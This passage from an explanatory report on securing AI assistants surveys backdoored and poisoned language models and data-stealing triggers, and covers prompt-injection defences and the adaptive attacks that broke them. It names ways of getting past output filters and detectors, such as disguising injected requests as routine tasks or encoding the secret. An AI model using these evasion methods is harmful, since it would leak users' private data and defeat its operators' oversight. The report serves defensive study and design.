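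An attacker who could only send queries learned less. Feng and Tramèr could still tell with certainty whether an example had been in the fine-tuning data, and they recovered whole images from a small, simple network. When the victim fine-tuned with differential privacy, the formal limit on leakage held, but the attacker learned nearly as much as it allowed. Some developers accept a loose limit (a large ε) because they expect real attackers to learn far less than it allows. Feng and Tramèr conclude that this is unsafe when the starting model comes from an untrusted source.

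A year later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, obtained much more through conversation alone. They tampered with four language models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on sets of 5,000 questions and answers, and then prompted them to repeat the questions. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when the attacker already knew the questions' opening words. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack recovered 9.1% of the questions even without the tampering, and 39.6% with it.

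The data came from public collections of general and financial questions, but for the letting agency the questions could be tenants' messages. The attacker would need to be able to message the agency's finished assistant, so an assistant open to the public is more exposed than one only staff can use.

The attack also depends on whether the developer fine-tunes the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Several popular training tools train on both by default, which makes the model memorise the questions. Training on the answers alone should prevent this particular attack, though it would not protect private details in the answers.

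The defences the researchers tried all had problems. Asking the model directly for its training questions exposed one version of the backdoor but missed another designed to avoid that check. Fine-tuning for longer could increase the leakage. Differential privacy reduced it, but often made the model much less useful.

### Screening the training data

If developers could remove poisoned examples before training, they would not need to find a backdoor afterwards. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned data through four guardrail models, which developers use to flag harmful content. The guardrail with the highest detection rate caught 7.8% of the examples the researchers had poisoned directly, but it also flagged 51.8% of the harmless examples. It was reacting to addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer service.

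The guardrails' one partial success was on the records from hostile websites, where a model called AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones. That would have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which could plausibly have produced a working backdoor. In the earlier website test, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 were enough for a leak rate of 99.1%. In the customer service setting, AprielGuard caught only 9.7% of the poisoned examples.

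Screening is difficult because a poisoned example may look harmless by itself. A call that sends customer data to a logging service could be part of the job or a theft, depending on what the customer asked for and who runs the service. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues similarly found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, which is a different kind of harm.

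### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the finished model but not its training data can try to find the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with downloadable weights. A model that has learned a backdoor may also have memorised some of the poisoned examples, so the scanner has it generate text without a prompt and searches the output for the trigger.

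*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated passages was related to the series, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner, and each passage was at most 30 tokens long. Still, the result suggests that a scanner that relies on memorised text will have more trouble with a trigger that has no fixed wording.

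*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger by examining the model's weights, without running the model. Its top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew about it and adapted, and in at least half of those the adaptation did not make the backdoor less effective. Some of the adapted models still had traces of the trigger in their weights, so a better search might find it. For now, a clean scan would offer little assurance about a model from an attacker who knows about the method.

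### Probes of internal activations

A defender can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier used to predict from these numbers whether the model is about to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) applied probes to backdoored models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Probes require access to the model's activations, so the letting agency could run one on its downloaded model, but only the provider could run one on a commercial assistant.

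Other work with activations shows how much the result depends on the data the defender uses to define normal. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a method that finds the main ways in which fine-tuning changed a model and raises an alarm when a task activates those changes unusually strongly. They set its normal range with data from similar but not identical tasks, as a real user might have to. The method detected every triggered task, but it also raised an alarm for 97% of the harmless customer service tasks and all the harmless website tasks, so its alarms barely distinguished triggered tasks from harmless ones.

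Pallakonda and colleagues compared activations in backdoored and clean models on requests without the trigger. The activations differed visibly in the models with 8 billion parameters but only slightly in those with 4 billion.

### Three ways to catch SilentCall

The same researchers had more success with three other methods, which differ in what they require of the defender.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main limitation |
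|---|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones | Every malicious call was the same |
| Make the model's output more random and look for malicious calls | The weights | The call appeared for 2.1% to 4.1% of harmless requests, and never with a clean model | The researchers already knew which call to look for |
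| Measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights | The original model and the exact training method | Backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones | The publisher may misdescribe the training |

The random-output method works because randomness weakens the link between the trigger and the harmful call, so the call sometimes appears without the trigger. If this happens for 2% of harmless requests, a tester who tries 200 of them has about a 98% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the trials are independent. By a similar calculation, even at normal settings, Back-Reveal's false activation rate of 0.3% gives a tester about a 95% chance of seeing at least one false activation in 1,000 unrelated questions. The tester has to inspect the tool calls, since the replies may look normal, and recognise a malicious call without knowing in advance what it looks like. Pallakonda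 and colleagues suggest using their tool-call classifier for that but have not tested the combination on other malicious calls.

Comparing weights is mainly an option for the sites that distribute models. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so the size of the change means little without a clean model trained in the same way for comparison. The letting agency would lack the clean training data needed to train one, and probably the computing power too.

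Checking tool calls is the most practical of the three, because anyone who runs the assistant can do it. A small classifier examines each call in about four milliseconds. On its own, it caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Calls it rates as critical go to a language model, which checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies them. This second check reduced the share of legitimate calls stopped by mistake to 1.73% and raised the average delay to about half a second per call.

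The perfect detection rate came from one malicious call repeated in thousands of conversations, and that call uploaded credentials, which is unusually easy to flag. The rate may not hold for other calls. Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrails that monitored their assistants' actions in real time, and neither made much difference. In customer service, the leak rate stayed at 100%. On websites, it was 91.7% without a guardrail, 84.6% with one and 92.7% with the other. Their malicious calls used tools that the assistant might have had a reason to use. A call like Back-Reveal's, which resembles an ordinary search, could be similarly hard to judge. Zhang and Pei recommend checking every kind of request for data from the assistant's memory, but they did not test this.

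### Records of a model's origin

The letting agency could avoid some of these problems by checking where its model came from. A developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files, and anyone can repeat the calculation on a downloaded copy. If even one weight has changed, the codes will almost certainly differ. A separate paper on stealing information about fine-tuning data, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), recommends checksums as a short-term way to make it harder to pass off tampered copies as the original.

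A checksum is less useful for the compressed copies that many people run. Compression changes the weights, so even an untampered copy won't match the original's checksum. The user then needs a record of who compressed the model and how, and has to trust that person too.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, points out that signatures, checksums and records of a model's history, even when complete, make the model easier to trace but do not establish that it behaves safely. The signature will be genuine even if the original publisher is the attacker or a developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages.

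Records of a model's origin help an operator who finds a backdoor. Further training is an unreliable way to remove it, so the operator will usually want to replace the model, and needs to know which earlier versions or other models share the tampered weights. The backdoor may also persist in compressed copies and fine-tuned versions that other people have made. Matsuoka adds that copies stored offline may remain in use after the publisher has withdrawn the original.

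### Backdoors in models that people use

Matsuoka's review of sources up to 5 August 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of a data-stealing backdoor in the weights of a model in use. It also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, whatever its purpose. Researchers built all the backdoors described in this section, including those in papers that appeared after his review. On his grading scale, their results are Level A evidence.

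Attackers have uploaded model files containing conventional malware to Hugging Face. This malware can run when a user's software loads the model, and it doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training. Malware scanners can find such code, but not a backdoor in the weights, which is only a pattern in billions of numbers.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that attackers aren't using backdoors than it would be for most attacks. A successful backdoor leaves no trace in the model's replies or benchmark scores, and a user who noticed stolen data might blame an injected email or a planted memory. To confirm a backdoor, investigators would have to reproduce the theft with the same weights in a clean system, which requires knowing the trigger. On the other hand, an attacker who publishes a model has to wait for someone to install it, connect it to private data and leave it a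 way to send that data out, while a malicious email can reach an assistant that already has the data and a way to send it.

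## Training and filters against leaks

Even if the mailbox assistant runs on an honest model from a careful developer, the attacker's email can still reach the context, and a request to the attacker's server can still leave. A model or a filter could detect the attack when the harness adds the email, while the model works out what to do, or just before a reply or tool call goes out.

### Marking untrusted text

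The harness can distinguish the user's text from text returned by a mail search, so it can put markers around each and instruct the model to treat the outside text only as information. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, works this way. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, as Alizadeh and colleagues did in their banking tests.

Both methods add little overhead, need no training and work with any model. The harness can also delete copies of its markers from incoming text so an attacker cannot forge them. But the model may still follow a persuasive request inside the genuine markers.

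Instructions in the system prompt have the same weakness. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim gave a simulated assistant a secret code and a rule against disclosing it, then had it summarise web pages that contained planted requests for the code. GPT-4o ignored ten kinds of plainly worded attack, with or without the rule. When the request was reworded to look like a routine part of the task, the model leaked the code in 31.9% of runs with the rule and 38.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A longer rule, which listed ways of passing on the code and banned disclosure in any form, stopped all 120 attempts. Without the catch-all ban, 39 of 80 attempts succeeded.

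### Training a model to rank its instructions

A developer can also train the model to give some sources authority over others. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's own rules come first, then the operator's system prompt, then the user's messages. Text that a tool returns has no authority of its own. The developer trains the model to follow the higher level in conversations where the levels conflict, such as one where an email contains a request the user never made. The training also needs conversations without a conflict, so that the model still follows directions in an email from, say, the user's landlord when the user wants it to.

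StruQ and SecAlign are two published training methods of this kind. StruQ divides the input into an instruction part and a data part with reserved markers, which the software removes from any outside text. Its training examples include planted instructions in the data part, paired with an answer to the real instruction. SecAlign trains on two replies to the same input x. One reply, y₊, does what the user asked, and the other, y₋, obeys the planted text. Training raises the ratio

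P(y₊ | x) / P(y₋ | x)

above its value in the starting model, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce.

Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model followed the injection every time. With the reworded requests, however, the SecAlign model leaked the code in 32.5% of runs and the ordinary model in 21.2%. SecAlign did not prevent these leaks, but this is poor evidence that it made them more likely, because identical runs elsewhere in the study differed by up to 13 percentage points. The test was a hard one because SecAlign's developers had trained it for text tasks, not tool calls, though many operators would want to use it with tool calls.

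### Classifiers that screen incoming text

A separate classifier can read the email before the main model does. It is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. It gives each text a score, and the harness removes or flags anything above a threshold. This is easy to add to an existing product, but an email written to resemble normal office correspondence may score low. Microsoft's classifiers let through EchoLeak's email and those of all three ReLeak chains.

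A larger model can do the same job with more understanding of the text. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini only to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 of the reworded pages and none of the clean ones. When the same model was the working assistant, it leaked the code in 62.5% of runs with reworded pages. The judge's prompt described the behaviour to look for, which gave it an advantage, and Rahman and Kim treat its perfect score as an upper limit.

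False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If a share r of all texts contain an injection, and a classifier flags a share t of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are real is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. At that rate, a classifier that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight real injections. An assistant that skipped every flagged page would be irritating to use. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more of the carefully disguised emails through.

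### Probes of internal activations

Probes can look for an injection as well as for a backdoor. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to tell whether the latest tool result in the context contained a planted instruction. The probe takes the list of numbers h that one layer of the model computes just before the model starts writing, and calculates

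z = w · h + b,

where w and b are values learned from labelled examples. A higher z means that an injection is more likely.

The researchers tested eight freely available models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo tasks. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with an injection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, system prompts and simulated settings that were absent from its training. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test data.

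Dong and colleagues' results suggest that an operator who cannot see a commercial model's activations could protect it by running a small open model beside it, only to detect injections. When they fed records of other models' work into one such model, Qwen3-8B, its probe detected the injections about as well as each model's own probe did.

They also tested the probes against attacks that another language model had rewritten until they succeeded. The AUROC stayed above 0.99 for both models, but the search selected rewrites only for fooling the assistant, not for lowering the probe's score. When they added a fixed sentence meant to suppress the signal, the lower of the two AUROCs was 0.956. Someone who trained an attack against the probe itself might do much better. An outsider cannot see a commercial model's activations, but anyone can download an open model and practise on it.

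The strong signal raises an obvious question about why these models obey injections at all. Dong and colleagues found the signal even in two models that had not yet received the training that turns a model into an assistant. In the finished assistants, the danger often never appeared in the written reasoning, or appeared there without changing what the model did next. Their proposed defence uses the probe as a switch. When the score passes a threshold, the harness starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions and keeps doing so for the next three turns. The results for four of the six models were:

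| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, warning when the probe fires | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, warning when the probe fires | Ordinary tasks completed, warning always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
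| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.0% |

A permanent warning stopped about as many attacks but disrupted far more ordinary work. These reductions apply to AgentDojo's existing attacks, not to attacks designed to beat the warning.

### Filters on replies and outgoing requests

An output filter checks only the replies and tool calls that the system is about to send, so it doesn't need to recognise the attacker's email. A simple filter blocks any output that contains a string from a protected list, such as an account number or password. Others look for anything in the format of a card number, or use a classifier.

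Its basic limit is that the same information can take many forms. Let s be the private string and o the output. A filter that can undo a set D of known alterations blocks o when

s occurs in d(o) for some d in D.

To get past the filter, an attacker needs one alteration that the filter doesn't cover, that the model can perform, and that the attacker can reverse. Rahman and Kim tested this on GPT-4o, requesting the code in both plain and altered form. The model leaked the code in 56.7% of runs with no filter and in 50.0% with a filter that looked for the exact string. A better filter, which could undo the expected alterations, cut the rate to zero. They then tried three alterations that this filter did not cover, and one of them got through every time.

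Other leaks contain no specific string that a filter could search for. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT leaked a medical assessment that it had composed itself. In another case, the choice of links revealed a user's name to Paul's website, although none of the web addresses contained the name.

A stricter filter that blocks anything that looks personal would also block legitimate emails, such as one the user asks the assistant to send giving their landlord the bank details needed to return a deposit. This email differs from a theft only in who receives it and whether the user asked for it, and neither can be determined from the account number. In Rahman and Kim's tests, the secret was an artificial code with no legitimate use, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence of how a filter would perform on real correspondence.

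The filter must also cover every route data can take out of the system, including tool calls and domain name lookups. It must act before the data leaves, which Microsoft's safeguard in SearchLeak did not do.

### What developers report

Several system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now include attack success rates for prompt injection. A limited search found no such rate for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and none from Google for Gemini 4. The closest available figures are for slightly older or related models, and most come from press accounts of the developers' documents.

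| Model | Test | Attempts | Adaptive | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser assistant, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | Unclear | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | Unclear | Unclear | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | Unclear | 0.41% |
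| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Unclear | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Unclear | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Unclear | On | 57.1% |

Only results from the same test are comparable. The security company Gray Swan ran one benchmark on several Claude models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on that benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to the article, OpenAI said in December that prompt injection might never be completely solved.

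The absence of successful attacks on browser assistants in the 129 scenarios is impressive. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for cases the developer didn't think of, rather than choosing at random.

The coding figure of 0.41% comes from a summary of Fable 5's system card by the company Digital Applied (2026). Its meaning depends on what the developer counted. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and those attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success.

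The February figures for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from the model's system card, show why the number of attempts matters. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even with the safeguards off. On a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. If repeated attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight. It took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. The safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter.

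Newer Claude models appear to resist injection better than earlier ones, but the available evidence doesn't include rates. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card for those models, reports better resistance to indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. Anthropic tested coding and computer-use assistants without the additional safeguards that customers get. In the same group of tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, so resisting injected instructions and refusing malicious users are separate abilities.

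OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, which are the ones that matter for a mailbox, therefore succeeded about 2.9% of the time.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, describes itself as the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from a test that breaks every model. If the claim is right, the model withstood the other known benchmarks but was not immune to attack.

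### Adaptive attacks on published defences

A low attack success rate means more if the testers tried hard to raise it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences with methods they adapted to each one. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported rates near zero. The results below are for defences against prompt injection.

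| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify incoming text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 71% |
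| MELON | Compares two runs of the assistant | 76%, or 95% against an attacker who knew the design |

MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If both runs produce the same tool call, the outside text must have caused it. This defense failed too, although it seems harder to beat than a search for suspicious phrases.

Meta SecAlign gives the clearest comparison. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which was accurate for the fixed attacks they tested, but the adaptive search raised the rate to 96% in the same environment.

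Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An operator who tests a defence only with software may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

The study tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. It assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the search against the classifiers used their confidence scores, which a real product need not reveal. The tests also had different goals. The one for StruQ, for example, only required the model to print a certain phrase. The percentages therefore do not predict how often an emailed attack would work, and they do not apply directly to the 2026 models above. They are still a reason to distrust any low attack success rate measured with fixed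 attacks. Even when a defence withstands a determined adaptive test, that does not prove it is secure.

### Checks on destination and origin

Marking, training, classifiers and output filters all examine content, which an attacker can vary almost without limit. Rahman and Kim conclude that checks on where data is going, or where it came from, are harder to evade. An attacker can reword the email or alter the code, but the request still has to go to a server the attacker can read.

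In one study, researchers reduced leaks to zero with an allow-list of destinations, and also by keeping the secret away from the part of the system that read the web page. They acknowledge that the allow-list result follows from the definitions, since a leak counted only if the secret went to an untrusted destination, and the allow-list blocked all such destinations. They also recommend tracking private data from its source and blocking anything derived from it, but they did not test this.

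The strongest of their six models was GPT-4o, which is now old, and each run allowed the assistant only one action. An assistant that tried again after a refusal, or split the secret across several requests, might have defeated some of the defences. The researchers also tried the reworded pages on the ChatGPT website and saw no leaks in 48 trials, but they could not tell whether a newer model, a classifier or something else was responsible. Current products may resist these attacks much better than the percentages suggest. The argument about altered data depends less on the model's age, because a more capable model can also alter data in more ways.

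### Uses of an imperfect filter

A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still protect many people from a careless one. If a filter reduces the success rate of a mass-mailed attack from 10% to 1%, it protects nine in ten of the people whose data would have leaked. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers worthwhile because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

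Adding more filters helps less than multiplying their success rates would suggest. The chance of getting past two of them, A and B, is

P(past A) × P(past B, given past A).

If two filters each let through 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the figure stays at 10%. Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several detectors used together, so an operator should look for filters that fail in different ways, such as a classifier on incoming mail and a check on outgoing requests.

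These defences also make attacks take more work, though unevenly. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new kinds of planted page by hand, and all 130 trials with them failed. But when they reworded one attack already known to work, they estimated that an attacker who tried three versions would succeed about 96% of the time. The defence is therefore hardest to beat for the first attacker, and becomes much easier to beat once a working example circulates. An operator can slow the search for a working attack by hiding the classifier's scores, limiting repeated attempts and retraining the filter on attacks that got through.

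A warning can be useful even when the model would have followed the email's instructions. If a probe or classifier raises an alarm, the harness can ask the user to approve any further tool calls, or block the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the session. These responses disrupt less work than deleting every suspicious email, so the operator can set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. If the alarm comes after the data has left, the operator can still search for other mailboxes that received the same message and check what their assistants did with it.

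## Access controls and limits on where data may go

Even when an injection fools the model, an operator can prevent the theft by limiting what the model can reach and where it can send data. The harness enforces these limits in ordinary code, so an attacker can't change them by rewording an email.

### Limits on what the assistant can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current job requires. The mailbox assistant only has to search messages from one address to find out whether the landlord has replied. It doesn't need the user's bank statements or permission to send mail. If the harness grants only that search, an injected request for the bank statements fails even if the model follows it.

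The harness has to set a job's permissions before the assistant reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested a way to do this for programming assistants. A separate model call predicts the necessary permissions from the user's request and the names of the project's files, without reading the files' contents. The harness then checks and freezes these permissions. When the assistant hands part of the work to a helper, the helper gets only the permissions for that part, so a helper that runs tests cannot edit the program.

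The injected action ran in 3 of 75 trials, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three looser arrangements. The assistant completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the looser arrangements. But Bouras and colleagues warn that their system does not keep data confidential, because a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still leak it.

When several people share an assistant, the harness also has to limit each search to what the person asking may see. The letting agency's document store could keep each file's access list with its passages and search only the passages the user may open. These copied lists need to be updated quickly when somebody loses access. Alternatively, the harness could search with the user's own account instead of one that can read everything. Checking permissions before the search also keeps documents the user may not see out of the ranking, whose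 scores can reveal that a document exists. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that connecting an app to ChatGPT does not override the permissions in the connected system.

The same separation has to cover memory, uploaded files and the containers where code runs, along with any service those containers share.

The harness can keep passwords and access tokens out of the model's context. The model requests a mail search and the harness then attaches the credential, so no prompt can make the model repeat it. This fails if the assistant can run commands on a machine where the credentials are stored in readable files. Hiding the credential also does not prevent its misuse, because an attacker who fools the model can still make it request actions that use the mail password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may allow access without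 establishing which actions anyone authorised.

Access controls do less to stop an outsider who emails instructions to the assistant than a tenant who tries to see other people's data. The user is entitled to the whole mailbox, and many tasks require the assistant to read a large part of it, so the operator also has to control where the data can go.

### Allow-lists and closed containers

An allow-list for the mailbox assistant might let it email only the user's contacts. The harness checks the recipient against the list and doesn't have to judge whether the message is private. The list should name exact recipients where possible, since allowing every address at a large mail provider would also allow the attacker's. For web requests, the operator should leave off the list any services that forward requests or let strangers collect data, as Teams, Bing and Google Forms did in earlier attacks.

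The strictest limit for containers that run code is no network access. The block has to cover name lookups and services shared with other customers, the two openings Check Point found. The vendor can install common software in advance so that programs don't have to fetch it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

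### Approval and habitual consent

The harness can also pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. Someone who sees that the assistant is about to send bank statements to an unknown address should refuse, even if the attack is new. But people who see many such requests stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to describe a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

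An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most approval requests with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A shell command is also harder to judge than the recipient of an email. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

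The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the assistant submitted for approval. They may have disliked those plans rather than found them dangerous, but they were evidently reading them. Users would probably read requests more attentively if the harness requested approval only for unusual recipients instead of for every action.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two requires such approval, or another reliable check, before an assistant combines untrusted content, private data and outward action in one session. Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant:

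- It reads only messages from trusted senders, and can then use the mailbox and send replies.
- It reads anything and can send freely, but has no real private data, as in a test environment.
- It reads the whole mailbox, but sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The last option suits most people who want help with their mail. Restricting senders protects less than it seems to, because a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of their account.

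An assistant can also change configuration during a session. It might research deposit law on the web without access to the user's mailbox, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the mail. That loss has to be permanent because hostile text from the web is still in the context. Meta accepts that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

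### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI sells a ready-made version of the third option, in which the assistant keeps the private data and loses most of its ways out. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covered at its launch in February, is an optional setting. The user gives up a good deal:

| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
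|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Cannot use the network |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them, but can use those the user uploads |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
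| Finance and shopping features | Unavailable |

Memory, file uploads and image generation still work with the setting on. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, or whether OpenAI trains on the user's chats. In company workspaces, administrators decide which apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them not to enable any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see. Reading from a trusted app is less risky because it is less likely to send data to an attacker, but it can still retrieve data that an attacker then steals by another route.

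OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT reads only stored pages in Lockdown Mode, so browsing sends no live request outside the company's network. A hostile instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort the answer. OpenAI does not promise that data cannot escape, and Check Point found a way to get data out through the preview feature before the September fix. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

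### Labels that stay with the data

Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions to every conversation, whatever data it contains. Information-flow control is more selective. It labels each piece of data, keeps the label on anything derived from it, and checks the label before anything leaves the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for AI assistants.

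One label names the people who may receive the data. Write R(x) for the permitted readers of x. If the assistant combines x with y, the result takes the stricter label, which contains only people who may read both:

R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

The harness lets x go to a set of recipients D only if every one of them is a permitted reader:

D ⊆ R(x).

A separate label records whether the data is trusted, and any mixture that includes untrusted text is untrusted. The harness allows a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if trusted data led to it. Since nobody can tell exactly which words influenced a model, the simplest safe rule is to give everything the model writes the strictest labels in its context.

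Suppose the user asks the mailbox assistant to tell the landlord that the user accepts the deposit figure in the landlord's last email. The harness treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The attacker has also sent a message to the mailbox, instructing the assistant to send out the user's bank statements.

| | Honest request | Injected request |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the message | The landlord's email | A bank statement |
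| Permitted readers | User and landlord | User and bank |
| Recipient | Landlord | Attacker |
| Is the recipient a permitted reader? | Yes | No |
| What led to the message | The user's request, which is trusted | The attacker's email, which is untrusted |
| Result | Sent | Refused on both grounds |

The harness doesn't have to detect the attack. Encoding or paraphrasing the statement wouldn't help the attacker, because the label depends on what went into the message, which neither would change.

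If the assistant drew on both the landlord's email and the attacker's for its reply, the permitted readers would be

{user, landlord} ∩ {user, attacker} = {user},

and the harness would refuse to send the reply to the landlord. The attacker could obstruct the user this way but not steal anything. The assistant can avoid the problem by using only messages from the landlord's address.

Sometimes the user wants to widen a label. If the landlord needs bank details to return the deposit, the harness will not send them until the user adds the landlord as a permitted reader. The user still has to approve this, but the approval covers one item and one recipient, so it is easier to judge than a stream of general requests.

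The simplest version of the scheme would block even the legitimate reply, because reading the landlord's email puts untrusted text in the assistant's context, and the assistant can then no longer send anything. A practical system has to let the assistant use the information in the email while preventing the email's text from determining which actions the assistant takes.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program, for example to find the landlord's latest email, extract the figure and send an acceptance. This model never sees the email. A second model reads the email and returns the figure, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records each value's source and permitted readers, and checks those records before every tool call. An attacker's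 text in the email might make the second model return the wrong figure, but it cannot add a step to the program.

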